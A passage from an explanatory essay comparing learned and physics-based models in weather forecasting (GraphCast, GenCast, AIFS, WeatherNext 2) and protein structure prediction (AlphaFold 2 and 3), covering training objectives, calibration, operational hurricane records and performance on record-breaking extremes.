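These formulas noticeably affect the forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the latest version of the IFS has a fundamentally different convection scheme, and its forecasts now carry rain further inland from showers that form over warm seas. The laws of motion did not change, so the improvement came from a better approximation. For showers, the IFS is a little like the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which describes the opening of membrane channels but not the molecules that open.

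Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters also run an ensemble. ECMWF runs 50 extra forecasts with the same equations, starting each from a slightly different state and adding random changes to the model as it runs. If the forecasts stay close together, forecasters can be more confident in them.

### GraphCast

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, contains none of these equations. Its input includes two states of the global weather, the current one and the one from six hours earlier (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Each state covers about a million points on a latitude-longitude grid, with 227 values at each point, including the temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights. The model also receives information that doesn't need forecasting, such as the time of day, the height of the land and the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere.

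The network first transfers the information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly around the globe. It then updates the mesh 16 times. In each round, every point combines its own numbers with those from the points it is linked to. Some links join neighbours and others span thousands of kilometres, so information can cross an ocean in a few rounds. Finally, the network transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change over six hours, and the program adds this change to the current state.

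GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in forty six-hour steps, each building on the one before, and takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. The IFS takes dozens of steps to cover six hours, and it calculates forces and flows at each one. No part of GraphCast's design calculates a pressure force or ensures that air is neither created nor destroyed. Instead, it computes each step using 36.7 million adjustable numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) note in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* that it is largely unknown how models like GraphCast perform their computations.

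Lam and colleagues set those numbers using 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, from 1979 to 2017, which comes to about 57,000 states at four a day. They first trained GraphCast to predict one step ahead, then gradually lengthened the training forecasts to 12 steps, or three days, so that it was also trained to work from its own slightly wrong output.

ECMWF made ERA5 by running 4D-Var over decades of old measurements, 12 hours at a time, with the version of the IFS that it used for most of 2016. ERA5 stays close to the measurements where there were many instruments, but it depends much more on the IFS where there were few, such as over a remote ocean in 1980. GraphCast's training data are therefore a mixture of observed weather and the behaviour of an older physics-based model. Because measurements keep correcting the reanalysis, the network can learn changes that the IFS would get wrong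 if it ran on its own. This helps to explain how a learned model can forecast better than the kind of model that made its data.

### Why squared error produces an average

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to make the average squared difference between its forecast and the reanalysis as small as possible. This has a side effect. Let Y be a future value that the present state leaves uncertain, such as tomorrow's wind in some town, and let x be the forecast. Then

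average of (Y − x)² = variance of Y + (average of Y − x)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when x equals the average of Y. So the best forecast by this measure is the average of the possible futures, even if that average could never happen.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit or miss a town, and the wind there will be 20 metres per second if it hits and 4 if it misses. A forecast of 12 is wrong by 8 either way, so its squared error is 64. A forecast of 20 is right half the time and wrong by 16 otherwise, so its average squared error is 128. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network towards forecasting 12, a moderate wind that would not occur in either case.

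When a storm's position is uncertain, the same averaging turns a sharp storm into a broad, weak one. The blurring increases with time because the possible futures diverge. Lam and colleagues also found that training on longer forecasts increased the blurring. The IFS does not blur this way because each run simulates a single possible future.

Averaging also causes errors in quantities that forecasters calculate from the output. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average eastward wind is zero. The wind speed calculated from that average is also zero, although the speed is 10 metres per second in both cases. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found that GraphCast underestimates wind speed considerably.

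Some of this comes from how the models are trained rather than from errors in how they represent the weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that weak extremes follow directly from training a model to output an average, so it is unfair to compare that average with a single run of the IFS. But they agree that nobody can interpret the average as a physically consistent state of the atmosphere. A scientist who wants to see how one particular storm might develop needs a different kind of forecast.

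### Models that give many possible futures

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that ensembles of several models trained with squared error tend to have too little spread, because each model already outputs something close to an average. Newer models include randomness in training, so each run produces one possible future.

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. Developers train this kind of model by adding random noise to real examples and having the network learn to remove it. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and uses the two most recent weather states to refine it, over several passes, into a prediction of how the weather will change over 12 hours. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise gives a different forecast. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019.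 Even 15 days ahead, individual forecasts were as sharp as real weather. Averaging 50 of them gave a blurry result like GraphCast's, as expected from the argument about squared error.

Other models avoid averages by using a different score in training, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In the version for two forecasts x₁ and x₂ of an outcome y, it is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|,

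and lower is better. The first part is the average error of the two forecasts. The second part subtracts half the distance between them, so forecasts that differ lose less. The table applies this score to the storm example.

| Strategy | Average squared error of each forecast | Average CRPS of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecast 12 | 64 | 8 |
| Always forecast 20 | 128 | 8 |
| Draw each forecast at random: 20 or 4, with equal chances | 128 | 4 |

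Squared error favours the wind speed that cannot happen. CRPS favours forecasts that hit and miss as often as the real storm would.

If one forecast in the pair is exactly right, the score doesn't penalize the other, however wrong it is, because its error and its distance from the first forecast cancel out. Lang and colleagues at ECMWF therefore trained their model on a blend of 95% of this score and 5% of an older version that gives less credit for spread.

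Their model is a version of the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), ECMWF's learned weather model. It receives fresh random numbers at every point of its internal grid, and the network learns in training to turn them into realistic differences between forecasts. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 receives only 32 random numbers at each step, which alter the network's calculations in the same way everywhere on Earth. As Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, they calculated CRPS separately for each place and quantity, so forecasts could score well even if a storm's winds didn't match its pressure or one town's weather didn't fit the next town's. But with only 32 shared numbers, the network can hardly vary one place independently of its neighbours, and in practice its maps are mostly coherent.

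Alet and colleagues also trained four separate networks to allow for uncertainty about what the networks had learned, and each network produces a quarter of the forecasts. WeatherNext 2 produces a 15-day forecast about eight times faster than GenCast because each step takes one pass through a network instead of several.

Several of these models are now in routine use. ECMWF put the AIFS ensemble, which makes 51 forecasts per run, into operation on 1 July 2025, a few months after a version that makes a single forecast (ECMWF, 2025). It launched the second generation of both on 12 May 2026, along with the latest version of the IFS, which still runs beside them. At that point ECMWF stopped running its experimental learned models, including GraphCast. Wessel and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also list WeatherNext 2 and GenCast as operational.

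### AlphaFold 2

Before AlphaFold, researchers had two main ways to predict a protein's shape by computer. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, call one mechanistic and the other empirical. In the mechanistic approach, researchers wrote a formula for the energy of any arrangement of the protein's chain and searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy. In the empirical approach, they found a related protein of known shape and assumed that the new protein had a similar shape. AlphaFold 2 is mainly empirical, although its design includes some geometry.

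AlphaFold's main inputs are the protein's amino-acid sequence and an alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins from many species. The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 80 in the folded protein. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless position 80 also changes. Even though the two positions are far apart along the chain, they therefore tend to change together over millions of years, which biologists call coevolution.

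couteiral, one of the reviewers of the AlphaFold 2 paper, dates the idea to 1994 in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* and explains why it took so long to work. If position 12 touches position 80, and position 80 touches position 140, then positions 12 and 140 will also tend to change together without touching. This is the barometer problem again. Researchers needed elaborate statistics and very many sequences to separate direct contacts from indirect ones. AlphaFold 2 learned to make this distinction from examples.

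The first part of the network, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers. The Evoformer has 48 successive blocks, each of which updates both tables.

In each block, the network takes two positions, multiplies their numbers together within each sequence and adds up the results over all the sequences. Statisticians do something similar to measure whether two quantities vary together. The network uses the total to update that pair's entry in the pair table. It then updates the table using three positions at a time. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. Jumper and colleagues therefore designed the network to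 update the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C. This makes consistent distances easier to learn but does not guarantee them. The pair table also influences how the network compares positions within each sequence in the next block.

The second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them in several rounds. Along the way, it often pulls apart neighbours that a chemical bond should join. A real chain could not do this, but this freedom lets the network correct one part of the protein without moving everything attached to it. Small networks then set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another.

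AlphaFold next feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, a procedure called recycling. Mehta states in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) that three rounds are usually enough for a protein with a well-defined shape. Finally, a conventional physics program can adjust the atoms slightly. Jumper and colleagues found that this removed impossible bonds and overlaps but did not make the structure more accurate.

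AlphaFold's recycling works differently from GraphCast's repeated steps, though the two look a little alike. Lam and colleagues compared each of GraphCast's six-hourly states with the reanalysis for that time, so the states on the way to next week's weather are also forecasts. They outline how the weather develops, but not what causes it. Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold's intermediate structures with the finished protein. These structures are drafts of the answer, and nothing in the training required them to match the stages through which a real chain folds. Experimenters have recorded very few folding pathways that anyone could have used in training. couteiral argues that the related sequences cannot make up for this shortage, because the order in which a chain folds left no trace in them.

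### How AlphaFold calculates its confidence

AlphaFold's confidence score for each amino acid, pLDDT, is short for predicted local distance difference test. The test compares a predicted structure with the true one. For each amino acid, it calculates the percentage of distances to nearby amino acids that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The test score is the average of the four percentages. An amino acid scores 80, for example, if the prediction gets 50% of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 80% to within 1, 90% to within 2 and all of them to within 4.

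During training, the developers knew the true structures, so they could calculate this score for every prediction. They trained a small extra network to estimate the score from the numbers the main network produced. A biologist who runs AlphaFold on a new protein has no true structure to compare with, so AlphaFold reports this estimate, called the pLDDT.

The score is therefore AlphaFold's estimate of its own error, learned from its errors on known proteins, and not a physical quantity such as the fold's energy or stability. It also covers only local accuracy. AlphaFold may predict two compact parts of a protein well but place them at the wrong angle to each other, and both parts can still have a high pLDDT. So AlphaFold also uses the table of pairs to estimate the accuracy of the overall arrangement.

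### AlphaFold 3 and other co-folding models

Proteins work by binding to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 predicted only protein structures. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, meaning it predicts the structure of a protein together with the DNA, RNA, drugs or metal ions attached to it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes to the design.

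First, the network processes the related sequences much less. Only four blocks handle them, and 48 further blocks then work mainly on the table of pairs. Second, a diffusion model replaces the structure module. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise in stages, much as GenCast does with weather. The rigid pieces in AlphaFold 2 suited amino acids, which all have the same backbone, but a drug molecule can have almost any structure, so the new model predicts the position of each atom. Abramson and colleagues also dropped the penalties for unrealistic bonds that AlphaFold 2 had needed in training, because a network that learns to remove small amounts of noise also learns how neighboring atoms are bonded.

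Diffusion made AlphaFold 3 prone to generating plausible, compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Diffusion models produce sharply defined outputs even when the prediction is uncertain, which can mislead when there is no single shape to predict. Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. In those predictions, shapeless stretches usually appear as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to represent them the same way.

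According to couteiral, several groups have since built models close to AlphaFold 3, including Boltz, Chai, Protenix and OpenFold, and Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, has released little information about how its successor, IsoDDE, works. couteiral sees a weakness in all of these models. A drug does not evolve, so there are no related sequences to show which part of a protein it touches. Boltz-2 brings back some physics and can steer each stage of the diffusion away from arrangements in which atoms overlap.

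### What the learned models borrow

The AIFS relies on the IFS for its daily forecasts as well as its training data, because both models start from the same analysis. For example, after an upgrade of the IFS changed the soil moisture in the starting states, the AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Slides from ECMWF (2026) call this "rain pox."

The second incident is more telling because the starting states had improved: the 2026 version of the IFS produced more accurate analyses. When ECMWF's scientists started AIFS forecasts from these analyses, the forecasts became significantly worse, and ECMWF (2026) reports that they recovered only after further training of the model on the new analyses. A model that had learned only how air behaves should have benefited from a better description of the air. The AIFS had probably also learned patterns specific to the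 older analyses, including their errors, and how to compensate for those errors.

Learned models may also pick up errors from physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS predicts temperature less well at night, when the air near the ground is still and hard to simulate. The learned models they tested had a weaker form of the same pattern, which Wessel and colleagues suggest may come from the training data. A few new models forecast directly from measurements, but most use an analysis from a physics-based system.

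AlphaFold depends in this way on laboratory experiments, not on a physics-based program. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, points out that it was built on decades of work by experimenters who determined protein structures one at a time. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that experimental structures still covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Jumper and colleagues supplemented the experimental data by having an early version of AlphaFold predict about 350,000 more structures, keeping the confident predictions and training a new version on both sets.

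AlphaFold 2's designers also built knowledge into it. The updates in groups of three reflect the geometry of triangles. Another part of the design ensures that rotating the whole protein does not change its predicted shape. Lawrence and colleagues regard such choices as a transfer of human understanding to the model, though that understanding is mostly geometric. AlphaFold 2 has no formula for the forces that fold a protein, except in the optional tidying at the end.

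AlphaFold 3 has even less built in. Its developers left out the rule about turning the protein and instead trained the network on randomly turned copies. The training data still contain some chemical knowledge, because crystallographers rely on known bond lengths and angles when they fit atoms to their X-ray measurements.

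## Scores on unseen outcomes and the record in daily use

People who rely on an opaque model can cite its record on outcomes that were not in its training data. Weather models add to their record every day. AlphaFold's record comes from blind contests and later experiments, which cover a tiny share of its predictions.

### How forecasters score a forecast

To score a forecast, meteorologists measure how far it was from what happened, then average the errors over many forecasts, because anyone can be lucky once. The average also depends on how hard the weather was to predict, so they compare it with the error of a crude baseline. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses a baseline called CLIPER5. It extrapolates from a storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms, and it contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues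 (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the NHC's review of its 2025 season, define the skill of a forecast as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_b is the baseline's error and e_f the forecast's. In the cases they used to compare models, the NHC's three-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position were wrong by 81.4 nautical miles on average, or about 150 kilometres. The baseline was wrong by 293.5. The skill was therefore 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5, or 72%.

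An ensemble needs a score for the whole set of forecasts, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Meteorologists also check its calibration by comparing the spread of the forecasts with the error of their average. If the spread is usually smaller than the error, the ensemble is overconfident.

### From benchmark tests to current comparisons

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on the weather of 2018, the year after its training data end. They compared it with the IFS on 1,380 combinations of a quantity such as temperature, a height and a number of days ahead. GraphCast had the smaller error on more than 90% of them. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 such combinations, and GenCast had the better CRPS on 97.2% of them.

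These counts leave out the size of each win, and the measures overlap, since a model that predicts temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next. GraphCast also had some advantage over a single run of the IFS because squared error favours its blurred averages, but GenCast had no such advantage under CRPS.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, scored three-day forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% better. But most forecasting centres statistically correct a model's raw output before issuing it. When Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble this way, its score improved by 14%, which reduced WeatherNext 2's lead over it to about 13% and GenCast's to between 3% and 4%.

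The uncorrected physics-based ensemble was also overconfident. Its spread was 65% to 70% of its error at short range and about 88% at five days. Both learned models were well calibrated, except that GenCast was slightly overconfident when it predicted a large spread.

### Learned models in daily use

Developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a past year. Results from daily use are harder to dismiss because developers issue those forecasts before the weather happens.

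ECMWF reports that both operational versions of the AIFS, the single forecast and the ensemble, are more skilful than their physics-based counterparts on most measures, both near the ground and higher up. The ensemble scores up to 25% better than its physics-based counterpart, but it does worse at some greater heights, for example on temperature about 16 kilometres up.

The short-range result depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. When ECMWF checked both ensembles against analyses from the IFS, the AIFS ensemble could appear less skilful than the physics-based one over the first few days. The deficit disappeared when ECMWF checked them against measurements from weather stations and balloons. A likely reason is that the analyses share some of the IFS's errors, which makes forecasts from the same model look better than they should.

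Daily use also reveals faults. ECMWF's list of known problems with the AIFS ensemble includes a spread that is larger than the error for a range of quantities, which makes the ensemble underconfident. The ensemble also forecast physically unrealistic traces of rain, less than 0.1 millimetres in six hours, in very dry regions. ECMWF reduced this spurious rain in the second version by imposing simple physical limits on the output, such as preventing negative amounts.

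The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, put its own learned models into operation in December 2025. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* how NOAA scientists made the main model, the AIGFS, by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast. NOAA also runs an ensemble version. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), its forecasts stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than those of NOAA's physics-based ensemble in early results. Its five-day forecast would then be about as good as the physics-based ensemble's four-day forecast.

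NOAA's third new system combines the learned and physics-based ensembles, and in initial tests it consistently beat both. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett points out that the two kinds of model make different types of error. If two temperature forecasts each have a typical error of 2°C and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 1.4°C. Averaging doesn't help if both forecasts always make the same error. The combined system's success therefore suggests that the physics-based forecasts still contain information that the learned ones lack.

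### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the NHC used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. One of them, a hurricane model from Google DeepMind, was trained on thousands of past storms as well as general atmospheric data. After each season the NHC compares every forecast with the "best track", its final estimate of where the storm went. The table gives average position errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues. In each column, every row covers the same forecasts.

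| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| NOAA, physics-based | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
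| CLIPER5 baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's three days ahead and slightly larger five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was 22% smaller five days ahead. By the NHC's own figures, an individual model beat the official forecast of storm positions at most ranges in 2025, although Hogsett maintains that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

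The samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. The NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so many of the 59 five-day forecasts concern the same few storms in similar conditions, and a five-mile difference between two averages means little. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts were unavailable for them.

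The NHC's staff could consult DeepMind's model as they wrote the official forecast, so comparing the two does not show how the model would do against forecasters working without it. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) notes that official errors usually rise and fall with those of NOAA's physics-based model. In 2025 that model's five-day error in the Atlantic was the highest in 20 years, yet the official forecast did better than its five-year average. DeepMind's model may be part of the reason. It was the best individual model for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October. NOAA rates it, in slides on the storm, as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast.

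A model can predict a storm's position well but its strength poorly. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts of wind speed had the same average error as the official ones, 14.6 knots, but in the eastern Pacific their error was larger, at 12.9 knots against 10.5 for the official forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the AIFS rivalled DeepMind on the position of storms in 2025 but predicted their strength worse than a simple baseline. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for the single-forecast version of the AIFS, which cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms.

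DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. Lowry cites figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, covering all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's, and the two forecast strength about equally well. The Atlantic added few cases, with NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counting ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias.

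Isaias hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The main physics-based ensembles had predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab, in which DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also clearly beat their physics-based counterparts on the storm's path. However, the director of the National Hurricane Center told NPR that the Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

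Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next, which matters to people planning an evacuation. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, so the NHC deliberately changes its own forecast gradually, giving up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest position errors, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones.

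Forecasters started using DeepMind's model because of this record, without knowing how it works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing makes researchers "a little uncomfortable, because we like to know why you're getting the right answer."

### AlphaFold in the CASP contests

CASP assessors score a prediction by laying it over the experimental structure as closely as possible. They then calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. If 70% lie within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 96% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 89. This score requires the whole shape to line up, whereas the local test behind pLDDT compares distances between neighbours. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

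In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins, which had no useful relative of known structure. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

X-ray measurements of one protein in the contest provided a further check on AlphaFold's prediction, because a badly wrong prediction would not have fitted them. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Germany and a CASP assessor, had spent about ten years trying to turn the measurements of this membrane protein into a structure. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, his team solved it in half an hour.

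By the 2024 contest, at least one team got the overall fold right for every compact protein unit assessed. The remaining errors were mostly in irregular stretches and in proteins that change shape when they bind to something else.

### Predictions compared with experimental maps

An experimental structure is an interpretation. Crystallographers measure how a crystal scatters X-rays, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and fit atoms into the map. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 such maps. They had calculated the maps without using the published structures, so that the comparison would not favour those structures.

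The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, and the predictions averaged 0.56. Many predictions matched closely. Others had the right local shape but a slight bend or twist that built up across the protein. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly removed such distortions, the predictions' average rose to 0.67.

Some disagreement between predicted and published structures is natural, because a protein's shape depends a little on its surroundings. Structures of the same protein in two different crystals typically differ by 0.6 ångströms, while the predictions typically differed from published structures by 1.0 ångströms.

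Terwilliger and colleagues also found serious errors in regions where AlphaFold's confidence was very high. Typical errors there were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of these regions were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. AlphaFold 2 does not account for drugs, metal ions or other molecules that may be attached to a protein, so the researchers recommend an experiment wherever such details matter.

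### Whether AlphaFold's confidence scores are calibrated

Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on newer protein chains and found that its confidence score, pLDDT, is well calibrated on average for proteins like those in the Protein Data Bank. But the correlation between pLDDT and measured accuracy was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. A biologist can therefore use pLDDT to choose between predictions, but the accuracy of any one prediction remains quite uncertain.

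The errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found at high confidence do not contradict this result. pLDDT estimates what percentage of an amino acid's distances to nearby amino acids are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. A score of 90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the amino acid is in the right place. An amino acid would score 90 if, for example, the four percentages were 70, 92, 98 and 100. In that case 30% of the distances would be off by more than half an ångström, which may be too much for someone fitting a drug into a pocket.

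AlphaFold gives low confidence scores (pLDDT) to much of its output. In the human proteins that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues studied, 36% of amino acids scored above 90, and 58% scored above 70. Many of the rest are in stretches that have no fixed shape to predict.

### From a class of cases to a single prediction

All these scores are averages over a class of cases, such as Atlantic storms in 2025 or protein chains that laboratories had recently determined. They are a reason to trust a new prediction only if the new case belongs to the same class. Even then, an average can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time on familiar kinds of protein, which make up 95% of the total, and 52% of the time on unusual kinds, which make up the other 5%. Its overall score is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52%, or 90%. Someone who knows only the overall score would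 expect predictions for unusual proteins to be right 90% of the time, rather than 52%.

Tomorrow's forecast is usually the same kind of case as last month's, though a forecast of record heat may not be. The model can also change, because developers update learned weather models within months or even weeks, so part of DeepMind's hurricane record comes from versions that forecasters no longer use. But Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a public ranking, scores learned and physics-based forecasts every day, so a model that starts to fail will soon fall to a lower place.

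Laboratories will never check most of AlphaFold's predictions this way. They add only about 15,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, while AlphaFold's database contains 200 million predictions. Even if every new experiment tested a different prediction, testing them all would take more than 13,000 years.

Laboratories also test a biased sample of proteins, because researchers choose proteins that interest them and succeed more often with those that form good crystals. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about predictions for proteins that are obscure or hard to handle. For most structures in the database, a biologist can judge the prediction only by its pLDDT and by the protein's resemblance to others with measured structures.

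## Weather and molecules unlike the training data

An average score is least informative about cases unlike any in the training data. The laws of motion still hold when temperatures break records, so a physics-based weather model can in principle simulate weather that nobody has seen, although its approximate formulas for showers and turbulence may be less accurate in such weather. Developers fit a learned model to past examples, and nothing guarantees how it will perform on cases unlike them.

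### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on record-breaking weather around the world. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017, which supplied most of the models' training data. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. A single heatwave can account for thousands of heat records, because the researchers counted each grid point separately every 12 hours.

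Across all the weather of 2020, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than a single run of the IFS at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the IFS beat both of them and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every lead time. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. The IFS's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the weather of 2018 and concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, or prediction beyond the range of their training data.

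### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a town's record is 40°C. On 80 of 100 summer days, the weather is settled and the temperature is certain to be 35°C. On the other 20, the weather is unsettled, and the temperature reaches 42°C on ten of them and 35°C on the other ten. A skilled forecaster can recognise the unsettled days but cannot tell which ten will be hot. She forecasts 35°C on settled days and 38.5°C, the average of the two possibilities, on unsettled ones. An alarmist forecasts 42°C every day.

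| Average squared error | Skilled forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| On the 10 record days | 12.25 | 0 |
| On all 100 days | 2.45 | 44.1 |

The alarmist's forecasts are perfect on record days but contain no information. The skilled forecaster knows everything that anyone could know in advance, yet she never forecasts a record, because 38.5 is below 40. GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather are in a similar position to hers, because their training pushes them towards a middle value of the possible futures.

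Zhang and colleagues checked for this dilemma in two ways. They picked out the cases in which a model forecast a record, whether or not one followed, and the IFS still had smaller errors than GraphCast. They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down to compare how many warnings were false when the models predicted the same share of records, and the IFS again did better. These checks suggest that its advantage did not come merely from forecasting records more often.

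### How the ranking depends on the score

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues published *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compared the IFS with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the weather records set in 2022. They checked all four against ECMWF's analyses. When they scored only the record days, the IFS was again generally the most accurate.

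They then used a score that covers every day but counts only what happens above the record. If t is the record, x the forecast and y the outcome, the score for heat is

s = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Lower is better, and a day on which neither the forecast nor the weather passes the record scores zero. With a record of 40°C, a forecast of 38 on a day that reaches 42 scores 4. A forecast of 42 on a day that reaches only 38 scores 12. A false alarm therefore costs three times as much as a miss of the same size. In the town above, the skilled forecaster averages 0.4 and the alarmist 21.6.

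By this score, the IFS did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer ranges. The counts for heat records, which combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
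| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The IFS correctly forecast more of the records, but it also forecast many that did not occur. The score above penalises those false alarms heavily, whereas a score restricted to record days does not count them.

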